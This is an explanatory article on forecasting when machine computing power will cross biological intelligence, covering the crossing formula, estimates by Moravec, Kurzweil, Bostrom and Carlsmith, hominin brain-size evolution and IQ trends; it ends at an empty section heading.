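# Comparing the growth of machine and biological intelligence, and predicting when the curves cross

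## How two growth rates give a crossing date

Computers have grown more powerful very quickly since the middle of the twentieth century, while brains have changed slowly over millions of years. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have often plotted the two trends on one chart, extended the faster one until it passes the slower, and taken the crossing point as a forecast of when machines will match people. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil made the best-known forecasts of this kind. The physicist Stephen Hawking drew the same contrast without giving a date when he told the BBC in 2014 that humans, "limited by slow biological evolution, couldn't compete". He had already contrasted the doubling of computer performance with the human intellect in 2001. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, quotes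 the BBC remark.

Every prediction of a crossing date compares a machine curve with a biological one. The machine curve tracks a quantity over time, such as the computing that 1,000 dollars buys, all the computing in the world, or performance on a task. The biological curve tracks the matching quantity for living things, such as the computing power of a human brain. The crossing date is when the two quantities are equal. Calculating it takes only a few lines of arithmetic, and some inputs affect the date far more than others.

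### Exponential growth and doubling time

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. Its doubling time is how long it takes to double. If a machine quantity stands at M today and doubles every Tm years, then after t years it stands at

M × 2^(t/Tm)

A quantity that doubles every two years is four times as large after four years, 32 times after ten and about 1,000 times after twenty. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that each doubling adds as much as all the growth before it. People tend to expect linear change instead.

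Some sources state growth as a percentage, others as a yearly multiple or a doubling time. The doubling time in years is the logarithm of 2 divided by the logarithm of the yearly multiple. Growth of 60% a year is a multiple of 1.6, so the doubling time is about a year and a half. Doubling every seven months means multiplying by 3.28 each year, or growing by 228%.

Exponential growth can be slow. On the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, Edward Felten gives the example of a savings account at 1% interest, which grows exponentially but takes about 70 years to double. The quantities relevant to AI grow much faster. According to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard that the research institute Epoch AI updated in November, AI chip performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles every 9 months, and the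 computation used to train leading language models doubles every 5.2 months.

On an ordinary chart, an exponential curve looks nearly flat for most of its length and then rises steeply. A logarithmic scale gives equal height to equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 1 million to 10 million. Each factor of ten is one order of magnitude, or about 3.3 doublings. Exponential growth is a straight line on this scale. A shorter doubling time makes the line steeper, and a change in the doubling time bends it. Kurzweil, in Scientific American, put the doubling time of computer speed per unit cost at three years from 1910 to 1950, two years from 1950 to 1966, and one year by the time he wrote. His line therefore bends upward, with about 13 doublings in the first 40 years, a factor of about 10,000, and eight more in the next 16. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*,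 drew a similar chart and captioned it "Faster than exponential".

### The crossing formula

Let the biological quantity stand at B today and double every Tb years. The curves meet when

M × 2^(t/Tm) = B × 2^(t/Tb)

Taking logarithms to base 2, which count doublings, turns each curve into its straight line:

log₂M + t/Tm = log₂B + t/Tb

Solving for t gives the time to the crossing:

t = log₂(B/M) / (1/Tm − 1/Tb)

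The numerator is the number of doublings that separate machines from biology today. The denominator is the number of doublings that machines gain on biology each year. The time one runner needs to catch another is calculated the same way, by dividing the distance between them by the difference in their speeds.

Suppose that a brain has 1,000 times the computing power of a present machine, and that machines double every two years. A factor of 1,000 is 9.97 doublings. If brains do not change, 1/Tb is zero, machines gain half a doubling a year, and the gap closes in 19.9 years. In an essay for Edge, Moravec estimated that the largest nervous systems have doubled in mass about every 15 million years since animals with signalling cells appeared. Setting Tb to 15 million years delays the crossing by 84 seconds.

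The slowness of evolution has almost no effect on the crossing date. If brains evolved a thousand times faster, doubling every 15,000 years, the crossing would come about a day later. Biological growth matters only when its doubling time falls to decades. A human population growing by 1% a year, like Felten's savings account, would delay the same crossing by seven months, and a workforce growing by 4% a year would delay it by two and a half years. If biological intelligence doubled as fast as machine intelligence, the lines would be parallel and never meet.

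Some published calculations leave out biological growth. *Human-level hardware timeline*, by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, calculates the years until hardware matches the brain in computing per dollar as T = log_R(H/C), where H is the computing a brain supplies per dollar, C is what hardware supplies per dollar, and R is the yearly multiple by which hardware improves. This is the crossing formula with a flat biological curve. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) models machines that take over the design of their successors once they reach the human level. In this model, the date also depends only on the machines' initial growth rate and on the human level relative to theirs.

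### How far the inputs move the date

With biological growth set aside, the crossing date depends on the size of the gap and the machine doubling time. The time needed to close the gap is proportional to the gap's logarithm, so even a large error in estimating the gap changes the date relatively little. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that if his upper estimate of the brain's computing power were ten times too low, the correction would "merely add three to five years". A tenfold increase takes about 3.3 doublings, and he assumed that each would take 12 to 18 months.

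Estimates of the brain's computing power, however, differ by much more than a factor of ten. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, consulted more than 30 experts for the funder Open Philanthropy. His main estimate was that capturing the brain's signalling and learning takes between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (arithmetic operations on decimal numbers per second). That range spans four orders of magnitude, or 13.3 doublings. With a two-year doubling time, going from the low end to the high end delays the crossing by 27 years, longer than the whole wait in the worked example.

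Bostrom's own forecast had the same problem. His dates spanned two decades because estimates of the brain's processing speed differed and the doubling time was uncertain by six months. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second, and he considered two estimates for the brain, 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷. Reaching the low estimate would take 6 doublings, and reaching the high one 16. He predicted a crossing between 2004 and 2008 using the low estimate, and in about 2015 or 2024 using the high one. The formula gives slightly earlier dates, 2004 to 2007 and 2014 to 2022.

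An error in the machine doubling time changes the wait until the curves cross by the same proportion. If the doubling time is three years instead of two, a 20-year wait becomes 30 years. Both doubling times appear in Kurzweil's history of computing.

| Machine doubling time | Where it has occurred | Years to close a 10-fold gap | 1,000-fold | 10,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2 months | Training of leading language models since 2020 (Epoch AI) | 1.4 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
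| 9 months | Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter since 2024 (Epoch AI) | 2.5 | 7.5 | 10.0 |
| 1 year | Computers in the late 1990s (Moravec) | 3.3 | 10.0 | 13.3 |
| 1.7 years | AI chip performance per dollar since 2023 (Epoch AI) | 5.6 | 16.9 | 22.6 |
| 2 years | Speed per unit cost, 1950–1966 (Kurzweil in Scientific American) | 6.6 | 19.9 | 26.6 |
| 3 years | Speed per unit cost, 1910–1950 (Kurzweil in Scientific American) | 10.0 | 29.9 | 39.9 |

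The rows measure different things, so each would need its own biological level, and a growth rate from one row can't be applied to a gap in another quantity. The crossing date also depends heavily on which trend is extended. Anders Sandberg and Bostrom estimated when a project with a million dollars could buy enough hardware for a brain. According to AI Impacts' *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*, they got 2019 to 2044 by extending the price trend for retail computers, and 2042 to 2087 by extending the one for supercomputers.

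Estimates of a single trend can also change. Grace (2015), writing for AI Impacts, estimated that computing per dollar grew tenfold about every four years. By 2017 the group was reporting that tenfold growth had recently taken 10 to 16 years, with four years as the longer-term rate. Its hardware timeline put the crossing −14 to 41 years away, where a negative number means it has already happened. Both ends of that range assume the slowest growth the group considered, 16% a year. At the fastest, 78% a year, the same estimates of brains and hardware give −3.5 to 10.5 years.

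Good data reduce the uncertainty in a crossing date but don't remove it. Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips doubles every 1.7 years, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.4 to 2.3 years. On that range, closing a thousandfold gap would take between 14 and 23 years. Growth has also been uneven. Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips. Extending the slow stretch would put the thousandfold crossing nearly 120 years away, compared with ten years for the fast stretch.

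### Rates, single machines and totals

Some comparisons of machines with biology give only the ratio of their growth rates. Moravec wrote that computers were growing "ten million times faster" than nervous systems had. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that the inputs to AI research effort are growing at least 600 times faster than human research effort. Such a ratio is not enough to calculate a crossing date, which also depends on how far apart the two quantities are now.

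The ratio also depends on the period over which growth is measured. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that AI effort grows 25-fold each year, an increase of 2,400%, while human effort grows by at most 4%, which gives a ratio of 600. Measured monthly, the same trends give growth of 31% and 0.33%, and the ratio falls to 94. The doubling times are 2.6 months and 17.7 years, and their ratio is about 80 whatever unit of time one uses. Since the crossing formula uses doubling times, 80 better describes how much faster AI effort is growing.

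Other authors compare one machine with one brain. This yields a date if the author specifies which machine. Bostrom used the fastest supercomputer in existence, and warned that AI researchers might wait up to another decade for access to one as powerful. AI Impacts used hardware that costs no more to run than a person costs to hire.

Comparing all machines with all human brains changes every term in the formula. The biological level is billions of times higher and grows with the population. The machine total grows because companies buy more chips as well as better ones, which is why Epoch AI's doubling time for computing power sold is much shorter than its doubling time for performance per dollar. In April 2024 the entrepreneur Elon Musk gave separate dates for the two crossings, guessing that AI would be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025 and that total AI computing would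 exceed that of all humans in five years. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of such forecasts, reprints the statement in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026) and notes that the prediction for 2025 failed. In July 2026 the Hungarian newspaper Népszava reported in *Elon Musk* (2026) that Musk still expected AI to overtake humanity as a whole in about five years.

Kurzweil compared one machine with all human brains combined. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) forecast that 1,000 dollars would buy the capacity of one human brain in 2023 and of the whole human race in 2049. The blog A Little Ludwig Goes a Long Way repeated these forecasts in *Ray Kurzweil -- Moore's law extrapolations* (2004). If the human race is taken as ten billion brains, capacity would have to double 33 times in 26 years, or about once every nine months. Kurzweil reported a doubling time of one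 year for his own day, so the 2049 forecast requires growth to speed up.

### Four assumptions behind a crossing date

The formula needs a common unit for machines and brains. Carlsmith compares the problem to asking how many bricks are "equivalent" to a steel bridge. One can sensibly ask how many bricks would be enough to build a bridge that does the same job, and he similarly estimates how much computing would be enough to do what the brain does. Even with a common unit, one must still choose a scale. Walsh objects that exponential growth in intelligence depends entirely on how one measures it, since the same growth is linear on a logarithmic scale. In Felten's example, the computing power used for chess grew exponentially for over 30 years, while the programs' Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength, rose in nearly a straight line. But Elo ratings are themselves a logarithmic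 measure of the odds of winning, so those odds grew exponentially.

The crossing date is useful only if the biological level is also known well enough. Carlsmith put the probability that matching the brain takes more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at under 10%. If it does take more, then with a two-year doubling time the crossing comes at least 27 years later than it would at the top of his main range.

The calculation also assumes that the machine doubling time stays the same until the curves meet. Bostrom doubted that Moore's law, the observed regular doubling of what chips can do, had much predictive power beyond about 2012, and both of his dates for the higher brain estimate fell after that. Growth also need not be exponential. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) tabulates growth curves ranging from slower than linear to those that reach infinity at a finite date.

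Finally, the crossing has to be relevant to intelligence. Walsh, adapting an idea from the writer Vernor Vinge, remarks that a faster-thinking dog is still unlikely to play chess. AI Impacts calls the implications of human-level hardware "not straightforward", because software could make up for weak hardware or waste strong hardware, depending on its quality. Carlsmith adds that a machine able to run a brain-like system may have far too little computing power to train one. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, for example, played about 5 million games in training. He also thinks training offers a partial way around the software problem, because it turns computation and data into software that nobody knew how to write by hand. A forecast that includes the resources needed for training therefore partly accounts for the difficulty of creating the software.

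## How fast brains and genomes grew in the fossil record

Moravec based his biological curve, which doubles every 15 million years, on two masses. In his Edge essay, he estimated that the largest nervous systems weighed a fraction of a microgram half a billion years ago and weigh several kilograms today. He judged that computers were growing ten million times as fast.

### Moravec's ratio of ten million

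If the first nervous systems weighed half a microgram and the largest living ones weigh five kilograms, the maximum mass has grown ten-billion-fold, or 33.2 doublings. Over 500 million years, that is one doubling every 15 million years. Both masses are uncertain, but changing them has little effect on the doubling time. Growth from 0.1 micrograms to eight kilograms gives 13.8 million years, and growth from 0.9 micrograms to two kilograms gives 16.1 million.

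A ratio of 10 million then implies that computers double every 1.5 years. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (2000) wrote that computer power for a given price doubled every two years before 1980, every 18 months in the 1980s and every year in the 1990s. Those rates give ratios of 7.5 million, 10 million and 15 million.

In the same article, he repeated the comparison using neuron counts instead of mass, and compared them with the number of bits of memory in large computers.

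| Neurons or bits | Nervous systems | Computers |
|---|---|---|
| A few hundred | Worm-like animals, 570 million years ago | About 1940 |
| 100,000 | First vertebrates, 470 million years ago | 1955 |
| A few million | Amphibians, 370 million years ago | 1965 |
| 100 million or more | Small mammals, 220 million years ago | 1985 |
| Several billion | Early primates, less than 65 million years ago | 1995 |
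| About 20 billion | Apes, 30 million years ago | 2000 |
| 100 billion | Humans today | 2005 (forecast) |

Both series grow from a few hundred to 100 billion, so their relative speed depends only on how long each took. The biological series took 570 million years and the machine series took 65, so the machine series grew 8.8 million times as fast. Moravec conceded that matching one neuron to one bit was arbitrary, but a different match would shift one line against the other without changing either slope.

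His series leaves out the dinosaurs that lived alongside the early mammals, so it is not strictly a record of the largest nervous systems. He estimated that those dinosaurs had several billion neurons, the same number he gave the first primates more than 150 million years later. Including the dinosaurs makes the curve nearly flat for that period.

Moravec also used the comparison to argue that engineers could retrace evolution. Natural intelligence had evolved in small steps, each producing a viable animal, and he expected robots to follow the same route much faster. He likened the light-seeking robots of 1950 to bacteria and the room-mapping robots of 2000 to guppies. He thought that perhaps by 2010 there would be "universal robots" with the computing power of a lizard, 5,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second), that could do almost any simple chore. Ordinary personal computers were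 faster than that by 2010, but nobody was selling such a robot.

### Other biological measures

Genomes grew far more slowly than nervous systems. Sharov (2006), in *Genome increase as a clock for the origin and evolution of life*, measured the functional, non-redundant part of the genome. Total genome length is a poor guide to complexity because similarly complex organisms can carry very different amounts of duplicated and inserted DNA.

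Sharov compared five groups: prokaryotes (cells without a nucleus), eukaryotes (cells with one), worms, fish and mammals. He estimated that the functional genome grew from 500,000 base pairs, the units of DNA, 3.5 billion years ago to 480 million in mammals. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the genome sizes gives a 7.8-fold increase per billion years, or a doubling every 337 million years. When he varied the two oldest points within their uncertainty, the increase ranged from 4.6-fold to 15.3-fold, with doubling times of 454 million and 254 million years.

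The line fits closely, with an R² of 0.97, but it is based on only five points. No genome survives from the first cells, so Sharov used the smallest genomes found in living prokaryotes and eukaryotes. Many of these belong to parasites, which may have lost genes. The doubling time between consecutive points ranges from about 230 million to about 570 million years. Sharov wrote that the data were consistent with exponential growth but did not prove it.

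If Sharov's line is extended backwards, it reaches a single base pair 9.7 billion years ago, about twice the age of the Earth. He therefore considered the possibility that life had arrived from another star system as bacterial spores. He also discussed a proposal by the biologists Eugene Koonin and Michael Galperin that evolution ran much faster just after life began. If they are right, the trend fits 3.5 billion years of data but fails just before the oldest data point.

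The doubling time is much shorter for human ancestors. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023) reviewed the volumes of fossil braincases from hominins, meaning humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees. The earliest hominins, about seven million years ago, had brains of around 350 ml. *Homo sapiens* in the late Pleistocene, towards the end of the last ice age, averaged 1,499 ml. That is 2.1 doublings, or one every 3.3 million years.

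The next table compares each measure with a machine quantity that doubles every 1.5 years, the rate implied by Moravec's ratio.

| Biological measure | Doubling time (million years) | How many times faster machines double |
|---|---|---|
| Hominin brain volume (Tattersall and colleagues) | 3.3 | 2.2 million |
| Mass of the largest nervous systems (Edge) | 15 | 10 million |
| Neurons in large nervous systems (Moravec) | 20 | 13 million |
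| Functional genome, fastest-growing groups (Sharov) | 337 | 225 million |
| Bacterial genomes (Sharov) | 756 | 504 million |
| Genomes of archaea, another group of prokaryotes (Sharov) | 1,080 | 720 million |

The ratio for functional genomes is a hundred times the ratio for hominin brains, so "ten million times faster" depends on Moravec's choice of measure as much as on evolution. This choice hardly affects a crossing date, though. Even the hominin rate would delay the crossing in the earlier thousandfold example by only six minutes.

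### Whether brain growth was exponential

A doubling time calculated from two endpoints doesn't show how the growth rate varied between them. *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (Gingerich, 2022) merges 14 earlier studies into one series of 233 hominin specimens from the past 3.2 million years, using the median published volume and age for each specimen. A straight line fitted to the logarithm of brain volume rises by 0.416 natural-log units per million years, a doubling every 1.7 million years. This is about half the doubling time for the full seven million years, because the series leaves out the slow early period.

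Gingerich then calculated the rate of change between pairs of dates and plotted it against the time separating them, with both axes logarithmic. Steady growth would give a slope of 0, because the rate would be the same over short and long intervals. Fluctuation around a fixed level would give a slope of −1, because the net change would stay about the same as the interval lengthened. Random drift would give a slope of −0.5. The slope for the fossils was −0.712, which means that brain size was more stable than drift would have made it.

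When he grouped the specimens into 100,000-year bins, four phases appeared:

- 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago: little or no net change
- 2.0 to 1.5 million years ago: growth
- 1.5 to 0.7 million years ago: little or no net change
- 0.7 million to 10,000 years ago: growth

Brains grew during only about 1.2 million of the 3.2 million years. The boundaries between phases are uncertain by several hundred thousand years, but statistical tests distinguished each phase from random drift. Exponential growth would be a rising straight line on Gingerich's logarithmic scale, so the two flat phases depart from it.

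Weber (2023), in *Quantum Leaps in Human Biocultural Evolution and the Relationship to Cranial Capacity*, also found that growth sped up about two million years ago. He fitted connected straight lines to 193 fossils without specifying in advance where the slope should change, and the fit placed changes at 2.1 million and about 113,000 years ago. His result is weaker evidence against exponential growth than Gingerich's, because Weber worked in millilitres, and a smooth exponential also bends upwards on that scale. The two studies give different dates for the start of the second period of growth.

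Individual fossils show how much the doubling time depends on the period. *Sahelanthropus*, which lived about seven million years ago, had a brain of about 365 ml. *Australopithecus garhi*, 2.5 million years ago, had one of 450 ml. The growth between these two specimens implies a doubling time of 15 million years, the same as Moravec's figure for all animals. From *A. garhi* to late Pleistocene *Homo sapiens*, the doubling time is 1.4 million years.

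Researchers also disagree about whether brains grew within species or when new species appeared. Tattersall and colleagues argue that most increases coincided with new species. They point to African fossils that many researchers assign to *Homo ergaster*, which show no consistent growth in brain size over some 800,000 years. *Homo heidelbergensis* then appeared about 600,000 years ago with an average brain volume of 1,227 ml, much larger than that of earlier African hominins.

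Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, reached the opposite conclusion. They collected 285 cranial capacities and assigned each specimen a species, an age and a body mass. To allow for uncertainty, they repeated these assignments 1,000 times and ran their models on 1,000 possible family trees. The models separated change within a species from differences between earlier and later species. Brains grew relative to body size within species, with no additional trend between earlier and later species. The growth was faster in more recent species and fastest in Neanderthals.

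Part of the dispute is about where one species ends and another begins. If researchers put two species under one name, a jump between them looks like gradual growth. Tattersall and colleagues believe the fossil record contains more species than anyone can yet identify. Püschel and colleagues got the same pattern when they tested other classifications, which makes their result more robust. However, several early species are known from only one usable skull. Püschel and colleagues also adjusted for body mass, whereas Gingerich tracked absolute volume, so his flat phases do not directly contradict their result. They too reject a single growth trend shared by all hominins.

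Since the late Pleistocene, human brains have shrunk. Tattersall and colleagues give an average of 1,330 ml for more than 500 modern skulls, compared with 1,499 ml for 29 older ones. This is a fall of 11%. (They put it at 12.7%, which is how much larger the older average is than the modern one.)

Short-term change can be much faster than the long-term trend. Gingerich estimated a typical change of 0.152 standard deviations from one generation to the next, more than a thousand times the long-term rate. On his scale, this is about 1.5% of brain volume. If brains kept growing by 1.5% every 25 years, they would double in about 1,100 years, and the crossing in the example would come 13 days later. Brains did not keep growing at that rate because increases and decreases largely cancelled out.

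### Milestones on a single curve

Kurzweil put biology and technology on the same curve by plotting the time between major events instead of brain size. In his 2001 essay, he argued that evolution speeds up because each stage provides the methods for the next. The first steps of life took billions of years, and major changes during the Cambrian explosion, when most animal groups appeared, took tens of millions. *Homo sapiens* took hundreds of thousands of years to develop. By the year 1000 a major technological shift took a century or two, and by 2001 it took a few years. He estimated that these intervals were halving every decade.

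Such a chart has no crossing date, because technology continues the curve that biology began. The forecast comes from extending the line until the intervals between events become extremely short. The usual version plots how long ago each event happened against the time until the next one, with both axes logarithmic. If each event is half as long ago as the one before, the list forms a straight line on this chart, whatever the events are.

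*New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (Schmidhuber, 2006) presents a list of this kind and explains why readers should distrust it. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, counted back from 2040 in 80-year lifetimes. Modern humans began to spread from Africa 512 lifetimes before 2040, people invented the bow and arrow 256 lifetimes before it, and agriculture began 128 lifetimes before it. The intervals kept halving through writing and the industrial revolution to the personal computer, half a lifetime before 2040. Schmidhuber, who was born in 1963, admitted that he wanted to see the convergence himself and that this might have led him to notice the patterns that suited him.

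Schmidhuber showed how a historian in 1525 could have made the same mistake. Printing came to Europe around 1444, Columbus reached America 48 years later, and the Reformation began about 24 years after that. If the intervals keep halving, they shrink to zero in 1540. He suggested that people and history books give equal space to ever longer periods as they go further back, so recent events always seem to crowd together. He added that the historians Kurzweil relied on were all contemporaries and probably shared this bias. The AI researcher Hutter (2012) cited him in *Can Intelligence Explode?* when warning about data selection in Kurzweil's plots.

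Some of the data came from another critic of Kurzweil, the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) wrote that a central graph in Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* used milestones Modis had collected himself. He had grouped 302 events from 15 timelines into 28 milestones. He acknowledged that only 12 of the timelines were independent, that he had supplied the dates for one, and that another consisted of his own guesses. He also acknowledged that some data came from an assignment a biology professor had posted online for a class.

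Modis accepted that change had accelerated but expected it to slow down. He assumed that all the milestones were equally important, and defined importance as the amount of change multiplied by the time until the next milestone, so a shorter interval means more change. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis (2002) fitted both an exponential curve and a logistic curve, which levels off at a ceiling, and preferred the logistic one. The 2012 chapter gave forecasts from each. On the exponential curve, the next milestones would come in 2009, 2015 and 2018, and by 2022 there would be one every six days. On the logistic curve, they would come in 2033, 2078 and 2146.

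The exponential forecast failed. About twenty years after *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis published an update noting that none of the forecast's first three milestones had appeared. The logistic forecast has not done well either. *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) counts AI as a milestone and dates it to 2023, ten years earlier than the logistic forecast predicted and 14 years later than the exponential one did.

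In the 2026 paper, Modis uses a new list of 14 milestones, from the control of fire to AI, and expects the next around 2050. He thinks the amount of change per milestone will have begun to fall by then. This prediction comes entirely from the fitted curve. His dates do not show a decline yet, since the last three intervals between milestones are 46, 46 and 28 years, and no interval on the list is longer than the one before it.

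Modis has also considered the objection about memory. In 2012 he described being told that Facebook was as important as the internet, wondered whether anyone would remember either in a thousand years, and conceded that forgetting alone could explain the exponential pattern. *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) offers two replies. First, a handful of events selected from 700,000 years are probably important enough for people to remember. Second, the forecasts depend mainly on the six most recent milestones, which fall in a period too short for people to have forgotten anything that important.

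These replies deal with forgotten events, but how the remembered ones are grouped matters just as much. Modis's 2026 list treats electricity, the telephone, radio, the car and the aeroplane as one milestone. Splitting them up would shorten the intervals around 1900 and change the fitted curve. Modis has also changed his dates. He dated the control of fire to 325,000 years ago in his 2012 list and 700,000 years ago in the 2026 one, and he moved agriculture from 19,200 years ago to about 10,000.

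Korotayev, in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective. A Re-analysis*, found that a simple equation describes Kurzweil's series almost perfectly, from the origin of the galaxy to the decoding of DNA. But a list shaped by memory, as Schmidhuber described, would fit just as well, so the close fit does not rule out that bias. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, told another critic, the writer Kevin Kelly, that by "singularity" he meant a horizon beyond which it is hard to see, like the edge of a black hole, and not that progress would become infinite. This clarifies the forecast but does not settle how the events were chosen.

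### Brain size and intelligence

Over long periods, brain size and behaviour changed together. Weber notes that Acheulean hand axes, a more advanced kind of stone tool, appeared about 1.8 to 1.7 million years ago, not long after brains began to grow faster. Throwing spears, tools with handles and built shelters appeared during the time of *Homo heidelbergensis*, which had a larger brain. Weber uses cranial capacity as a rough proxy for cognitive ability, but warns that the two do not match one to one. There is also no agreed scale for comparing artefacts as different as a hand axe and an ivory figurine.

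Over shorter periods the link often fails to hold. Australopiths, the group that includes *A. garhi*, began making stone tools more than 2.6 million years ago, and their brains did not grow as a result. Neanderthals and late Pleistocene *Homo sapiens* had brains of about the same size. Our own species fits the link worst, because its average brain size fell after symbolic thought began, which Tattersall and colleagues date to around 100,000 years ago. They suggest that thinking in symbols needed less brain tissue than the older, intuitive way of thinking. If this hypothesis is right, people became more capable as their brains shrank.

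Dividing brain size by the size expected for the animal's body helps only a little. The result depends on the formula for expected size, and researchers usually do not know how heavy a fossil animal was. A skull also shows little about the size of different brain regions and nothing about how densely neurons were packed.

Tracking the largest brains or genomes adds another bias. Moravec acknowledged that new designs are as likely to be simpler as more complex. But the simple end is already crowded, while an organism slightly more complex than any before it sometimes succeeds and sets a new record. The record can therefore rise even if most lineages do not become more complex. Sharov left out plants partly because their functional genomes had grown more slowly than those of vertebrates. Weber excluded *Homo floresiensis* and *Homo naledi* as side branches. They lived about 100,000 and 300,000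 years ago, respectively, with brains of roughly 430 and 510 ml, little larger than those of australopiths. Including them barely changed his results.

Comparing the largest brains is reasonable when the machine curve also tracks the best computers available, but the animal with the largest brain is not the most intelligent. The nervous systems at the top of Moravec's mass curve weigh several kilograms and belong to whales and elephants, while a human brain weighs about 1.5 kilograms.

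## Whether human intelligence is growing now

Forecasts of when the curves will cross cover decades, and fossils can't show whether human intelligence changes over so short a time. Most forecasters treat human intelligence as fixed, but in 2001 Hawking compared how quickly people could improve themselves with the pace of improvement in computers.

### Hawking's 18 years and 18 months

The German magazine Focus asked Hawking whether intelligent robots or genetically engineered people were more likely to succeed humanity. He replied that genetic engineering could improve the human race, but slowly, because "one will have to wait about 18 years to see the effect", whereas computers "double their speed and memories every 18 months". He saw a real danger that computers would develop intelligence and take over. He thought it more urgent to connect them directly to the brain, so that they would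 add to human intelligence instead of opposing it. He gave the Daily Telegraph the same answer in October 2001 (Highfield, 2001).

English-language news reports had somewhat distorted Hawking's words by translating them back from German. Associated Press' *Physicist Warns Humans About A.I* (2001) quoted him as contrasting computers with "our intellect", but his own text contrasted them with genetic change. It also quoted him as recommending genetic engineering "if we want biological systems to remain superior to electronic ones". *Hawking misquoted on computers taking over* (Angelica, 2001) published the original wording after Kurzweil's website asked Hawking for it. Angelica noted that he had recommended brain-computer connections to prevent a takeover, and genetic engineering as a longer-term measure.

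In 18 years, a computer that doubles in power every 18 months doubles 12 times and becomes 4,096 times as powerful. To keep up, genetic engineering would have to multiply human capacity about 4,000-fold in one generation. But Hawking's 18 months is a doubling time, whereas his 18 years is the delay before any improvement appears. If machines start a thousandfold behind and double every 18 months, they catch up in 15 years. The first engineered children would grow up three years later, too late to change the crossing date however large the improvement.

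Kurzweil made this point within days of the Focus interview, in a reply that Angelica (2001) posted in *Hawking on AI dominance*. He called genetic engineering through the birth cycle "absurdly slow". Gene therapy for adults would avoid the wait, but he thought it would fail too, because any brain built from DNA relies on slow electrochemical signals. He estimated that electronic circuits were already 100 million times faster. He agreed with Hawking about brain connections and proposed making them with nanobots, microscopic robots that would communicate wirelessly with neurons. He expected that even these would let people keep pace with AI only until about the middle of the century.

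### The rise and fall of test scores

Intelligence tests provide the longest series of measurements of living people. In the 1980s James Flynn documented that average scores had been rising for decades, a trend now called the Flynn effect. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*, a study of Danish men born between 1940 and 2000, cites two large meta-analyses (studies that pool earlier results) that put the rise at about three IQ points per decade. *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* gives three to four points per decade for fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, compared with two for crystallized intelligence, which draws on acquired knowledge.

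Scores have since levelled off or fallen in several countries. The Danish study cites a review that found declines in seven European countries among people tested between 1975 and 2012. Norway has especially good data because its armed forces tested most young men. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg, of the Ragnar Frisch Centre for Economic Research in Oslo, analysed these scores in *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018). They found that average scores rose among men born from 1962 to 1975 and fell among those born from 1975 to 1991.

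Some researchers had blamed such declines on less able parents having more children. Bratsberg (2019), in *Norwegian IQ scores are falling*, explains how the study tested this idea by comparing brothers. If lower-scoring families were having more children, the population average would fall, but younger brothers would not inherit worse genes than older ones. The researchers allowed for the fact that later-born sons tend to score lower and that brothers of very high or low scorers tend to be closer to the average. They also corrected for missing scores, which had become more common among men with low-scoring brothers. After these adjustments, the rise and fall in scores within families matched the trend across families. The causes were therefore environmental, although the study did not identify them.

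Later research casts doubt on whether changes in test scores reflect changes in ability. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries*, a 2026 review, cites evidence that changes in how the Norwegian test works and in which abilities people specialise may explain the trend better than a change in intelligence. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* found that Austrian scores rose between 2005 and 2018 while the correlations between different abilities weakened. Those correlations are the evidence for general intelligence, or *g*, so a higher average score need not mean higher *g*.

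### Why IQ has no doubling time

An IQ score describes a person's rank within a population. Test makers give the test to a representative sample, then set the average score at 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, at 15. A score of 115 is higher than about 84% of the sample. The scale has no point for zero intelligence, so a score of 115 does not mean 15% more intelligence than average, and a score of 200 would not mean twice as much.

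The score therefore depends on the comparison group. *To g or Not to g?* examined 1,187 children who took one of three versions of the same test between 1957 and 1999. Average IQ rose from one generation to the next, but it fell from older to newer versions of the test. Newer versions compare children with a more recent sample, which usually scores higher, so the same performance results in a lower IQ score.

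Treating a gain of three IQ points per decade as 3% growth gives a doubling time of 234 years, but that number is meaningless because it depends on the test's scale. If test makers had set the average at 500 and the standard deviation at 100, the same gain would be 20 points, or 4%, and the doubling time would be 177 years. The crossing formula requires a growth rate that does not change with the choice of scale.

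The gains also don't translate simply into greater ability. If scores rose three points per decade, the average person of a century ago would score about 70 by today's standards, below about 98% of people now. *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* cites a warning by Dworak and colleagues that younger generations outperform older ones on similar tests without being "smarter" in practice.

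### Genetic selection in Iceland

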